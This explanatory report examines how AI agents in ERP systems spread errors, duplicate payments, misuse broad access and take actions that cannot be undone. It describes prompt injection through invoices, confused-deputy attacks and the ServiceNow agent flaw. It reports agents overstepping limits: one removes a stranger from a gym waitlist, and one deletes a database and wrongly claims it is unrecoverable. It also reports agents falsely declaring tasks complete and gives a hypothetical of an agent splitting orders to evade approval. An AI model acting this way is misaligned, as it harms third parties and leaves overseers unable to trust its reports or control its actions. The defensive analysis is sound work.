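Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between shared and isolated errors in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They gave groups of AI agents questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and planted errors in the material. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when only one agent received the wrong information, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. The largest model they tested was the most accurate without planted errors, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent had the wrong information.

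These figures can't predict losses in purchasing, because the test used small groups of Qwen models and no business records. But the explanation probably applies to purchasing too. An agent with correct information can offset another agent's mistake, but not if both have the same wrong information. In the pack-size example, a second agent that checked the orders against the material records would have found a pack size of 1 there too. To notice the error, it would have needed another source, such as an old invoice or a photograph of the case.

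Automatic jobs spread errors further because they start on a schedule or when a document reaches a certain status, whether or not the earlier work was correct. Suppose an agent has to update the prices of 300 materials, stops after 180 because a connection fails, and marks the job as complete. That night's orders will use a mix of old and new prices.

*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes an agent that fails at step three of seven and carries out the remaining steps anyway, using incomplete data. The agent works on a platform that helps chain businesses manage schedules, training and resources. When Pan and Hou removed the separate agent that verified results, 15.1 per cent of the tasks that the working agents marked as complete were incomplete. They were evaluating their own product, which isn't an ERP system, but the tasks came from real businesses. The result suggests that an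 agent's own report that it has completed a task isn't reliable enough to trigger the next one.

A cascade can also spread to the company's suppliers, because they treat its purchase orders as demand. A supplier that receives an order for twelve times the usual quantity may buy more raw materials. Supply-chain researchers use the term "bullwhip effect" for swings in orders that grow as they pass from customer to factory.

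In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in the Beer Game, a classic teaching simulation. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each decides every week how much to order from the next. In the best setup, agents cut costs by up to 80 per cent compared with teams of students. But when the researchers repeated the game with identical customer demand, the agents' orders varied from run to run, which means the agents themselves had added instability. The variation grew towards the factory and over time.

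Orders also grow along a supply chain when people place them. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that orders grew along a chain of agents, but with much less variance than in earlier studies of human players. Replacing human buyers with agents could therefore make a supply chain steadier on average, but the company could still have an occasional very expensive week.

### When one agent relies on another

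The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) describes a longer chain. The guidance comes from six cyber-security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. In its scenario, a group of agents plans the work, retrieves information and carries out actions, and the agents delegate tasks to one another without strong checks.

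1. A small flaw in the way the software coordinates them makes the agents plan the same work repeatedly and pass on vague tasks.
2. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until parts of it fail.
3. Some agents fill the gaps with invented output, which the next agents accept as true.
4. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool. The tool feeds harmful instructions back into the system, compromises another agent and exposes sensitive data.

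The scenario is hypothetical, but its first three steps need no attacker and are easy to imagine in an ERP system. For example, an agent that looks up stock might get no answer from the warehouse database and report zero. A purchasing agent would then order a full replacement, creating an order with a document number, a supplier and a delivery date. The payment agent would receive only the finished order, which doesn't show that the stock lookup failed.

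Some measured evidence suggests that agents pass errors on in this way. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six widely used frameworks for running groups of agents. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some setups where one agent was a reviewer.

In two frameworks where a supervisor agent directs workers, an error that started with the supervisor reached all the agents, while one that started with a worker reached only 10 to 16 per cent. SAP's assistants direct specialised agents in a broadly similar way, so a company might reasonably check the assistant that gives out the work more closely than the agents that do it.

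Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those used for epidemics. Let β be the probability that an agent adopts an error from another agent's message, and δ the rate at which agents drop it again. Let ρ measure how strongly the agents are connected in loops, where messages can come back to earlier agents. A small error grows at first if

β × ρ > δ

If five agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 4. The researchers fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for a decentralised group, so βρ is 1.48, about 59 times δ. Making agents somewhat more sceptical would therefore barely help.

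Purchasing, however, usually resembles a one-way chain, which this condition doesn't describe well. A chain has no loops, so ρ is zero, yet each agent can still pass the error to the next. If the error had a 92 per cent chance of being passed on at each hand-over (the value fitted for a layered group), it would survive four hand-overs about 72 per cent of the time (0.92⁴). This assumes that each agent has only one chance to adopt the error and never drops it.

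These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. When they inserted a plain false claim as a message instead, it reached the final result in fewer than one in eight runs in most of their tests.

Later agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers on general-knowledge topics along chains of up to three agents. The average score for unsupported or false claims, where lower is better, fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed some true material along with the false.

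This is good evidence that extra agents don't always make errors worse, but it may not apply to business records. A model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis from its general knowledge. It has to look up how many units a particular supplier puts in a case, though, and the ERP system may contain the same wrong number.

The way agents share work also affects how many errors they make and how well they perform. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. Agents that worked separately, with no check on their output before it was combined, amplified errors 17.2 times. A central coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. These figures refer to errors in the record of the agents' work, not failed tasks. Groups did up to 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis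 that they could divide into parts, but 39 to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks where each step depended on the last. Most of the purchasing process is closer to these planning tasks.

It is less clear whether better models will solve the problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that they may make it worse. In its tests, large models agreed almost completely and corrected almost nothing, while small models stayed more independent. A more capable model gives more persuasive reasons, even for its mistakes. But stronger models are also much better at checking the records themselves, at least when the records can show which answer is right.

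### Paying twice

Suppose an agent tells the bank to pay the bearing supplier €4,800 and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, it may still be waiting in a queue, or the bank may have paid and its reply got lost. The agent can't tell which happened. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the supplier may go unpaid.

Engineers solve this with idempotency. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a supplier's bank account number is idempotent, because the second attempt writes the same number again. Paying €4,800 is not, but a unique request key can make it safe to repeat:

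1. Before the first attempt, the agent's software creates a key for this payment, such as PAY-88213-1, and stores it.
2. The bank receives the request, finds no earlier use of the key and pays €4,800. It saves the key along with payment number 90071.
3. The reply never reaches the agent, so the agent sends the request again with the same key.
4. The bank finds the key, makes no second payment and returns number 90071.

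The key also works if the first request is merely late. Whichever request arrives first makes the payment, and the other has no effect.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. The software needs to reuse the original key for every retry. If it calculated a new one after the time period had changed or another agent had taken over, the bank would treat the retry as a new payment. Two instalments of €2,400 on the same invoice need different keys, or the supplier will receive only the first.

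Many services don't accept such keys. An agent can then check whether the payment exists before trying again, but Mansoor and colleagues note that this leaves a gap in which duplicates can still occur. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how much this matters. He gave nine models tasks on six simulated services, including a billing service, and made requests fail in controlled ways. The six strongest models duplicated actions at very different rates depending on the fault:

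| What went wrong | Cases with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply did not arrive | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strong models handled a missing reply well because they checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18 per cent of these cases. When the request itself was late, even the strong models checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and then the first one went through. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

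These percentages apply only to cases where Li caused a fault, so they don't show how often agents pay twice in normal use. Without a fault, the agents produced no duplicates.

Waiting longer is only a partial solution. An agent that always retries after an hour will create a duplicate whenever the original request takes longer. Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee that an action happens only once unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. But when every service accepted keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1".

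The ordinary software used to connect an agent to an ERP system often repeats failed requests automatically, before the model sees that anything went wrong. When Li switched this on, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent. Agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the cases where they had caused a duplicate, which is consistent with the Odoo tests, where agents also tended to report success. A clerk who relied on these reports would have had little reason to look for a second payment.

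### Do existing ERP controls contain the damage?

Errors could spread this way long before agents existed, because ERP systems already linked orders, stock and payments. A clerk who typed the wrong pack size would have set off the same planning run. Companies use matching, tolerances and the period close to catch such errors. These controls stop many cascades, but each depends on a comparison, and an error that affects both sides of the comparison gets through.

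| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way match | An invoice for more than the company ordered or received | An order that was wrong from the start |
| Tolerances | A large difference from the agreed price or quantity | Many small differences, or a wrong agreed price |
| Period close | Disagreements with bank statements and stock counts, and unusual costs | Orders that have not yet reached the ledger |

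Matching is good at stopping errors that begin late in the process. If the supplier had delivered 200 cases and billed for 2,400, the system would have blocked the invoice. Matching could not stop the pack-size error because the order was wrong and the receipt and invoice matched it. Matching can also let duplicate invoices through, as it did at the company in Trustmi's review.

Tolerances limit each difference but not the total. With a 2 per cent tolerance, an agent that accepted a 1.9 per cent overcharge on every invoice would cost a company with €10 million of purchases about €190,000, and no invoice would be blocked.

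At the period close, accountants can find errors that matching misses, because they compare the books with outside evidence and with normal costs. Suppose the manufacturer values its materials at a fixed €5 a unit. The 15 orders that had arrived would produce an unexplained difference of €1.98 million, which an accountant would almost certainly investigate. But the other 25 orders, with an excess of €3.3 million, would not appear in the ledger, because the goods had not arrived.

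How easily an accountant can find a repeated payment depends on what the agent recorded. If the bank paid twice but the ledger shows one payment, comparing the ledger with the bank statement reveals the mistake. If the agent recorded both payments, the two records agree, and the accountant has to notice that the supplier has received more than it billed.

The objection is right that agents use existing routes, and no published comparison shows that their errors spread further than people's. The stronger reason for concern is speed. A clerk opening 40 material records one by one might wonder by the third why the materials were suddenly all listed as single units, whereas an agent can change all 40 in a few minutes. The next planning run would then use the wrong records that night, while the close, which might reveal the error, could be four weeks away.

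## What changes when an agent holds broad access rights?

In the pack-size example, the agent could spoil 40 records because its account had permission to edit all of them. Broad access rights can make an agent's mistakes larger. They also weaken two long-standing controls: the log that shows who did what, and the rule that several people must handle a payment. People with no access to the ERP system may also be able to influence an agent that has it. The public evidence, none of which comes from a live ledger, consists mainly of government guidance with invented scenarios, a flaw in a workflow platform and an incident at a gym.

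### Whose account does the agent use?

An agent needs an account in the ERP system before it can post anything. A company can let the agent use the account of whoever gives the instruction, put it on a service account (an account for programs) that several agents or users share, or give it its own account. The choice affects what the agent can do and what an auditor can find out later.

For example, Anna, a buyer at the pump maker, tells an agent to order 400 bearings:

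| Account | What the ERP log shows | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's own | Anna created the order at 10:14 | An agent did the work |
| Shared service account | A service account created the order at 10:14 | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| The agent's own | The purchasing agent created the order at 10:14 | Anna gave the instruction |

An agent that uses Anna's account can do only what she is allowed to do, but employees often hold permissions they never use. For example, Anna may still be able to approve invoices because she once worked in accounts payable and nobody removed her old permissions. She is unlikely to start approving invoices again, but an agent looking for a way to finish a task might do so, and the log would show that Anna approved them.

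A shared service account must have every permission that any of its users needs. If buyers, accountants and warehouse staff all use the same agent, its account can place orders, pay invoices and post stock, even though no single employee is allowed to do all three. The May guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warns against sharing the secret keys that agents use to log in, because anyone who steals a key can pose as a trusted agent.

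The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys. Administrators can then limit a purchasing agent to purchasing and tell its orders apart from Anna's in the log. An auditor still needs a record of the instruction to find out who asked for an order, so the most useful log entry would name both Anna and the agent.

An error can be hard to trace when several agents share the work. In one scenario in the guidance, planning, retrieval and execution agents handle a payment together, and each leaves only part of the record. An auditor might see which account released the money but not which agent introduced the wrong amount.

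An agent may also keep outdated permissions if the software checks them only when the agent starts. For example, if Anna moves to the sales department in November, an agent that started in October could go on placing orders with her old permissions.

### How segregation of duties breaks down

The pump maker receives a €4,800 invoice for a machine repair from a firm it has never dealt with. Nobody created a purchase order, so the system has nothing to match the invoice against. Normally, a clerk creates the supplier record after checking that the firm exists, the production manager approves the invoice if the repair took place, and a treasurer releases the payment. A fake invoice would have to get past all three people.

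An agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments could create a supplier using the name and bank details on an invoice. It could then approve the invoice because the details match the new supplier record, and release the payment because the invoice is approved. The agent would have checked the invoice only against details copied from it, so an honest mistake by the agent would be enough for the company to pay a fraudster.

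Companies use role checks to look for this danger. The checking software has a list of permissions that no account should combine, such as creating suppliers and releasing payments, and searches each account for those combinations. This works reasonably well when each account belongs to one person, but agents can break that link:

| Arrangement | Does the role check find a conflict? | Who makes the decisions? |
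|---|---|---|
| Three employees with separate accounts | No | Three people |
| One agent with all three permissions | Yes | One agent |
| One agent that borrows three employees' accounts | No | One agent |
| Three agents with separate accounts and one owner | No | Three agents under one person's control |

When a rule splits a task among three people, an agent using three employees' accounts can do the whole task while the log records three people doing their parts. Dividing the task among three agents still leaves one person in control if that person owns all three and can rewrite their instructions.

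Segregation of duties has always been an imperfect control, since employees can collude and a small company may have only one bookkeeper. But a dishonest employee has to persuade a colleague, who can refuse or report the attempt, while the owner of three agents can use them to perform the separate duties without persuading anyone.

The company still has two independent decisions if Anna's agent can only prepare orders and invoices, and the treasurer releases payments from an account that no agent can use. The guidance also recommends dividing duties among agents, which helps contain a fault in one of them. This division does little against a dishonest owner unless different people control the agents.

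### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights uses to do something they couldn't do themselves. Suppose a trainee who isn't allowed to release payments asks an agent that uses a shared service account to release one. If the agent's software doesn't check the trainee's permissions first, the ERP system checks only the agent's permissions, which are sufficient, and sends the payment.

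The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a more serious case, in which an organisation lets an agent manage purchasing approvals and communication with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output.

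If an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, they can use carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do. No alert goes off, because the agent has permission for all of these actions. The log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, so the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows a weakness in how companies might assess risk. A security team could reasonably rate a tool that looks up delivery dates as low risk because the tool itself cannot access the ledger. However, the tool needs much closer attention once an agent with payment rights relies on its output.

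Employees can also misuse the agent. In another of the guidance's scenarios, someone outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access to the files. An ERP agent that can correct supplier records and delete their change history would create a similar opportunity.

### Instructions hidden in documents

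An attacker may be able to manipulate an agent through the text of an invoice or e-mail, without compromising any software. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as text in the same input, so it may mistake a note on an invoice for an instruction and act on it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An ordinary ERP program does not interpret such a note as an instruction, whatever it contains.

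Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* explains that an instruction on a web page, hidden from human readers, could induce an agent to reveal its user's personal data. OpenClaw is a free program that lets people run an agent through chat apps. The six agencies' guidance describes a fraudulent e-mail that persuades an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malicious software. Neither example involves an ERP system, but many companies publish an address for invoices, so almost anyone can send text to an agent that reads the invoices.

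Developers can train models to give their user's instructions priority and can filter suspicious text. According to the guidance, strong controls on inputs can partially mitigate many common risks. Filtering is particularly hard in purchasing because genuine documents are full of requests. A supplier may properly ask for delivery to a different gate or payment to a new bank account. A filter that blocked every request would block much of the company's business. To handle requests correctly, the agent has to know who is entitled to ask for what.

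The harm an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. An agent that can only read invoices might give the accountant a false summary. If it can also send e-mail, it might disclose prices or bank details. An agent that can both change bank details and release payments could send money to a criminal, even if the criminal has no user account in the ERP system.

### The flaw in ServiceNow's agents

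A flaw in ServiceNow, which is a workflow platform rather than an ERP ledger, shows how an agent's rights can make an ordinary security fault much worse. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* says the flaw could let someone who hadn't logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do.

The security company AppOmni discovered the flaw and reported it on 23 October 2025. It found that an outsider who knew only an employee's e-mail address could get past the usual login checks and run AI agents as that employee. Any later action ran under the employee's identity, so an investigator who trusted the account name would have suspected the wrong person.

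AppOmni judged the risk from impersonation alone to be fairly small. The flaw became severe because ServiceNow shipped its software with an agent that could create records in any table, including those for users and their roles. An outsider could have used this agent to create an administrator account. A company could therefore have been exposed without deciding to give an agent such broad rights. ServiceNow later removed the agent.

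The flaw affected certain versions of two applications, Now Assist AI Agents and Virtual Agent API. AppOmni, which sells protection for this kind of software, told eSecurity Planet that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers used the affected applications (*ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation*). The figure doesn't cover Fortune 100 companies that aren't AppOmni customers.

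ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after the report. According to The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow applied the fix to most of the installations it hosts and gave patches to partners and to customers who run the software themselves. It published its advisory in January 2026, when there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### What an agent may do and what its user meant

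An agent can misuse its access without being attacked. In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who runs an AI document company in Melbourne, asked an agent to book him into a popular pilates class. The agent ran on OpenClaw and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, moving Bird from fourth to third.

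The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's software checked whether a user had the right to make a booking or join a waiting list for a particular person, but not whether a user who cancelled a place was the person who held it. When Bird told the agent to put the other customer back, the software rejected the request because the agent had no right to join a list on someone else's behalf.

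| Action | Did the software accept it? | Did Bird want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Book a class within the gym's limit | Yes | Yes |
| Remove another customer | Yes | No, by his account |
| Put that customer back | No | Yes |

The software's permissions were therefore broader than Bird wanted in some ways and narrower in others. They also differed from the gym's rules, which presumably didn't let customers remove one another.

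In a notice on 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described the removal as an unintended way of doing what the user had asked, without his explicit approval. It classed the case as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves a goal but in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

Sources disagree on how far the agent departed from Bird's request. The Next Web reports that it removed the customer before Bird asked whether it could move him up the list, whereas Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts his request first. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature could provide. Roth has a point if Axios has the order right, although a receptionist given the same request would probably have refused. The details also rest largely on Bird's account. Sigmalive's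 *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, notes that he declined an interview and had deleted his blog post about the incident.

It is unclear how often agents overstep in this way. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test runs, but that is weak evidence of how often agents would take such actions in ordinary office work.

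An agent could use its access rights in ways the company forbids even if the ERP system has no software flaw. Suppose a production manager tells an agent to get €9,600 of spare parts ordered today. Orders above €5,000 need approval from the head of department, who is on holiday, so the agent places two orders of €4,800. The ERP system accepts both because each is below €5,000. The company's purchasing policy forbids splitting orders, and the manager may only have wanted the agent to find out who else could approve the order. Narrower permissions would reduce the harm from such a misunderstanding, but any agent that can place orders without approval can also split them.

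## Which actions in an ERP system cannot be undone?

An action is irreversible if the organisation cannot undo its effects on its own at an acceptable cost. In an ERP system, these are mostly actions that have reached someone outside the company, such as a supplier, a customer or a bank. How far an action has gone often matters more than its type. For example, if an agent splits a €9,600 order for spare parts in two to avoid an approval, the buyer can delete both orders before they leave the company's system. Once the supplier has accepted them, the buyer has to ask the supplier to cancel.

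SAP's and Microsoft's manuals describe fairly precisely which corrections their ERP systems allow. There is less evidence about what happens once an action has effects outside the company. The best-documented case is a human mistake at a bank. Two of the cases involving AI are second-hand accounts of unnamed companies, and no source reports that any of the AI cases happened in an ERP system.

### State, time and consent

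Whether a company can undo an action depends on the state of the record, how much time has passed and whether anyone else has to agree. In Business Central, Microsoft's ERP system for smaller companies, a user can cancel a posted sales invoice if the customer has not paid and the goods have not fully shipped. After payment, the user has to create a credit memo by hand and reimburse the customer, according to Microsoft's *Correct or cancel unpaid sales invoices*.

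| Action | Means of correction | Time limit | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order or invoice | Edit or delete it | Until someone sends or posts it | Usually nothing, apart from a log entry |
| Master-data change | Change the record back | None, but the next automatic job may use the wrong value | Every document created with the wrong value |
| Posted invoice | Reversal document or credit memo | Easiest before the period closes | The wrong document and its correction |
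| Order sent to a supplier | Cancel it with the supplier's consent | Best before the supplier buys materials or ships | Possibly a cancellation fee |
| Shipped goods | Recall the delivery or arrange a return | Depends on the carrier and the contract | Freight costs, and goods that the customer has used or damaged |
| Bank payment | Reversal through the banks, or a refund | Five banking days for a common type of US transfer | Any money the recipient has spent or won't return |
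| Payroll run | Reverse the payments or adjust later pay | The same five days for that type of transfer; employment law may limit deductions | Employees with too much or too little money in the meantime |
| Tax filing | Corrected return | Set by tax law | The first return, and possibly interest or a penalty |
| E-mail | Send a correction | None, but people may act on the first message | A message that the recipient has read |
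| Deletion | Restore a backup | As long as the company keeps the backup | Possibly a gap where entries made since the backup are missing |

A company shouldn't judge an action only by how easily someone can reverse it. For example, anyone with the right permission can correct a supplier's bank account number in the master data in seconds, but the correction doesn't recover a payment that already went to the wrong account.

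Deletion, on the other hand, can look permanent when it isn't. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database without permission and told him that nobody could restore it. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that Replit recovered the data from saved checkpoints. The database wasn't part of an ERP system, but the case suggests that staff should check for themselves what they can recover, because the agent may be wrong.

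### Why posted documents stay on record

For example, an agent posts a €4,800 repair invoice as €8,400. An accountant who finds the mistake doesn't change the figure. The accountant posts a reversal, a new document that cancels the effect of the first while both stay on record, and then enters the invoice correctly:

| Document | Repair costs | Debt to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoice | +€8,400 | +€8,400 |
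| Reversal | −€8,400 | −€8,400 |
| Correct invoice | +€4,800 | +€4,800 |
| Result | €4,800 | €4,800 |

SAP's *Executing Reversal and Clearing Reset* explains that a reversal document contains an entry for every ledger entry in the original document, with the opposite sign. The two documents refer to each other, so an auditor who finds one can find the other.

Accounting law is one reason for this method. Section 239(3) of the *German Commercial Code*, in Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf's English translation of the law as of December 2020, forbids changing an entry in a way that hides what it originally meant or leaves unclear whether someone made the change at the start or later. The rule also covers electronic books. If an accountant typed €4,800 over €8,400 to correct a mistake, the books would show the right amount but hide the error. Someone who had stolen the difference could hide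 the theft in the same way.

Keeping both documents also helps a company investigate an agent. If the agent could erase its mistakes, nobody could count them or look for a pattern.

An ERP system can properly delete some records instead of reversing them. When a user undoes the year-end close in Dynamics 365 Finance, Microsoft's ERP system for larger companies, the software deletes the closing and opening entries without posting a reversal. Microsoft's *Can't reverse a transaction* explains that an opening balance only summarises the previous year and doesn't represent new business.

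### Undoing a purchase in the right order

To correct the books after a purchase, an accountant generally works backwards from the payment. The first step is to undo the clearing, which is the link between an invoice and the payment that settled it. SAP won't reverse a document while any of its entries are cleared. In the pump maker's €4,800 purchase of bearings, the steps have these effects:

| Step | Effect on the ledger |
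|---|---|
| 1. Undo the clearing | No balance changes, but the invoice counts as unpaid and the payment no longer belongs to an invoice |
| 2. Cancel the invoice | The debt to the supplier falls by €4,800, and the liability for goods without an invoice rises by €4,800 |
| 3. Reverse the goods receipt | Stock and the liability for goods without an invoice both fall by €4,800 |

After the third step, the ledger shows no bearings in stock and records that the supplier owes the company €4,800. An agent could carry out all three steps correctly and report that it had reversed the purchase, even though the supplier would still have the money and the bearings would stay in the warehouse until someone sent them back.

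The order in which staff reverse a goods receipt and cancel its invoice depends partly on the company's settings. SAP's *Return Delivery in Goods-Receipt-Based Invoice Verification* describes purchases in which each invoice refers to a particular delivery. For these purchases, staff have to cancel the invoice first unless the company has chosen a setting that lets them cancel it later.

Sometimes a supplier's invoice and its goods receipt each prevent the other from being cancelled. Some companies let SAP create the invoice automatically from the goods receipt. SAP's *Cannot Delete Supplier Invoice Created via Evaluated Receipt Settlement (ERS)* describes a user who tries to remove such an invoice and gets a message to cancel the goods receipt instead. When the user tries that, the system refuses because of the invoice. An agent that followed each error message could go back and forth between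 the two documents.

In Dynamics 365, a user can't reverse a purchase order invoice directly and has to create a credit note instead. No one can reverse an electronic payment to a supplier. *How to Correct Purchase Order Invoices Sent to the Wrong Vendor* (Struble, 2024), a consultant's guide, recommends backing out the invoice and the receipt, then starting again with a new order. If the company has already paid, Struble adds, it must also void that payment and pay the right supplier. Dynamics 365 wouldn't allow the void if the payment was electronic.

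An agent may also lack the tools to correct its own work. An SAP support note for the cloud version of S/4HANA, the company's main ERP system, includes the error message "Reversal of already cleared or reversed postings is not supported" and a customer's question about whether another programming interface could reverse them. A company should therefore test whether an agent can reverse a posting through the same connection it used to make it, because otherwise a person will have to reverse it.

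A reversal can fail too. SAP's *Resetting the Reversal after Termination* covers cases where a user reverses a batch of postings and some of the reversals go wrong, perhaps because an account has since been cleared or a cost centre has closed. The user has to find the faulty reversals and reverse them before trying again.

### What a closed period changes

If the accountants have closed October when someone finds the €8,400 repair invoice, SAP requires a reversal date in an open period, such as November. October's repair costs then stay €3,600 too high, and November's are €3,600 too low. The total for the two months is right, but managers may already have used October's figures to cut the repair budget.

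The limits can be stricter in purchasing. According to SAP's *Allowed posting period error when reversing supplier invoice (MIRO)*, S/4HANA Cloud allows purchasing and stock postings in at most three periods: the current period, the last period of the previous financial year and, if the company has enabled it, the period before the current one. For an invoice from an older period, SAP describes the normal reversal as blocked and suggests correcting the accounts with new entries.

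An agent could make matters worse by following one of these suggestions. The manual entry in SAP's note, as printed, has the same effect on the accounts as an ordinary supplier invoice. To cancel the invoice, the entry would need its debits and credits swapped. An experienced accountant would probably notice, but an agent might copy the steps, and the system could accept the entry because its debits equal its credits. SAP does tell readers to check with their finance team first.

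Closing a whole year restricts corrections further. In Dynamics 365, a user can't reverse a transaction from a year that has been through the year-end close, even if a month in that year is still open. The company can undo the close first, but Microsoft suggests a new correcting entry may be easier. If that entry goes into the closed year, the accountants have to run the year-end close again.

SAP's *Cancellation of Clearing not possible* gives a legal reason for such limits in Business ByDesign, an ERP system for medium-sized companies. Undoing a clearing from a closed year would make the old invoice unpaid again and create an open tax item in that year. SAP says the law does not allow this, so the user has to create a new document.

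### Correcting the 40 wrong orders

When the manufacturer in the pack-size example discovers its mistake, the 40 orders are at four different stages:

| Stage | Orders | Excess | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | 10 | €1.32 million | Delete the orders |
| Confirmed by the supplier | 15 | €1.98 million | Get the supplier's consent to reduce them |
| Received but unpaid | 10 | €1.32 million | Return the extra goods |
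| Received and paid | 5 | €0.66 million | Return the extra goods and get a refund |

The company can remove only a quarter of the €5.28 million excess on its own. If someone had noticed the excess before the system sent the first order, the company could have deleted all 40 orders.

The company is in a weak position to cancel the 15 confirmed orders. The suppliers have done nothing wrong, and some may already have bought materials. A supplier might readily agree to cancel if it sells the same item to many customers, but might refuse if it makes the item specially for the company.

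Returning the goods is harder still. The suppliers delivered exactly what the company ordered, so it can't send the goods back as faulty. It has to load and ship 33,000 unwanted cases, 2,200 from each of the 15 deliveries. The company still has its money for ten of the deliveries. For the other five, it has to persuade the supplier to return €660,000 or accept credit towards later purchases. In Business Central, staff can't cancel an invoice directly once the company has paid it. Sparkrock's *Correct or cancel unpaid purchase invoices* explains that they have to create a credit memo and can add a return order to manage the goods.

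Correcting the mistake could be expensive even if every supplier cooperates. If suppliers charged a hypothetical 10 per cent to reduce the confirmed orders and 15 per cent to take goods back, the fees would come to €495,000, which is more than the €480,000 the correct orders would have cost.

The stock records need correcting too. Someone should change the pack size back to 12 immediately, before the next planning run uses it. But if a clerk then enters a return of 2,200 cases, the system may try to remove 26,400 units from a delivery that it recorded as 2,400. It would be safer to reverse the original goods receipt and enter a new one for the 200 cases the company is keeping. This works only if the units are still in stock. If production has used some, someone will have to count what is left.

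### When the money has left

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is the main US network for payroll and many payments to suppliers. Nacha, which sets its rules, requires a reversal to reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of the payment's settlement date. If a duplicate payment settles on a Monday, the company normally has until the following Monday to reverse it, so an accountant who discovers the duplicate at the end of the month would often be too late.

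A company can reverse a payment only to correct specific errors, not because it regrets the payment, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). Failing to fund the payment isn't one of those errors. The recipient's bank doesn't have to process the reversal, and it may return it if the account has too little money. The Clearing House (2021), a US payments company, answered a question about a company that had paid someone twice and tried to reverse one payment. The recipient's account didn't have enough money, so the reversal failed. The company could try again, but only within the five days allowed for reversals.

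The sender's bank can also ask, for any reason, that the recipient's bank return a payment. Under the rules in Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the recipient's bank must answer within ten banking days, but it can refuse the request.

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It mistakenly sent them another $894 million of its own money, enough to pay off the rest of the loan three years early, and some lenders refused to return it. People made the mistake, and they were using loan software rather than an ERP system.

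According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), staff had to process the interest by entering the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and directing the principal to an internal account. They needed to fill in three fields to keep the principal inside the bank, but filled in only one. All three people who reviewed the transaction believed that one field was enough.

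The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and a prompt to continue, but it didn't show the amount. The employee clicked "yes" because he expected the interest to leave.

He found the error the next morning, when he compared the previous day's incoming and outgoing payments. His colleagues first suspected a software fault. Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 that afternoon. Around 200 lenders returned $385 million, but investment managers acting for another 126 lenders refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it because Revlon was in serious financial trouble and investors were buying shares of the loan for 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

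Citibank sued within a week, and a judge temporarily barred the managers from spending the money. New York law normally requires people to return a mistaken payment, but it makes an exception for some creditors who receive money they are owed. The trial court applied this exception and let the managers keep the money. The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022, more than two years after the payment. It found that the lenders had enough warning of the mistake and that Revlon didn't yet owe them the principal.

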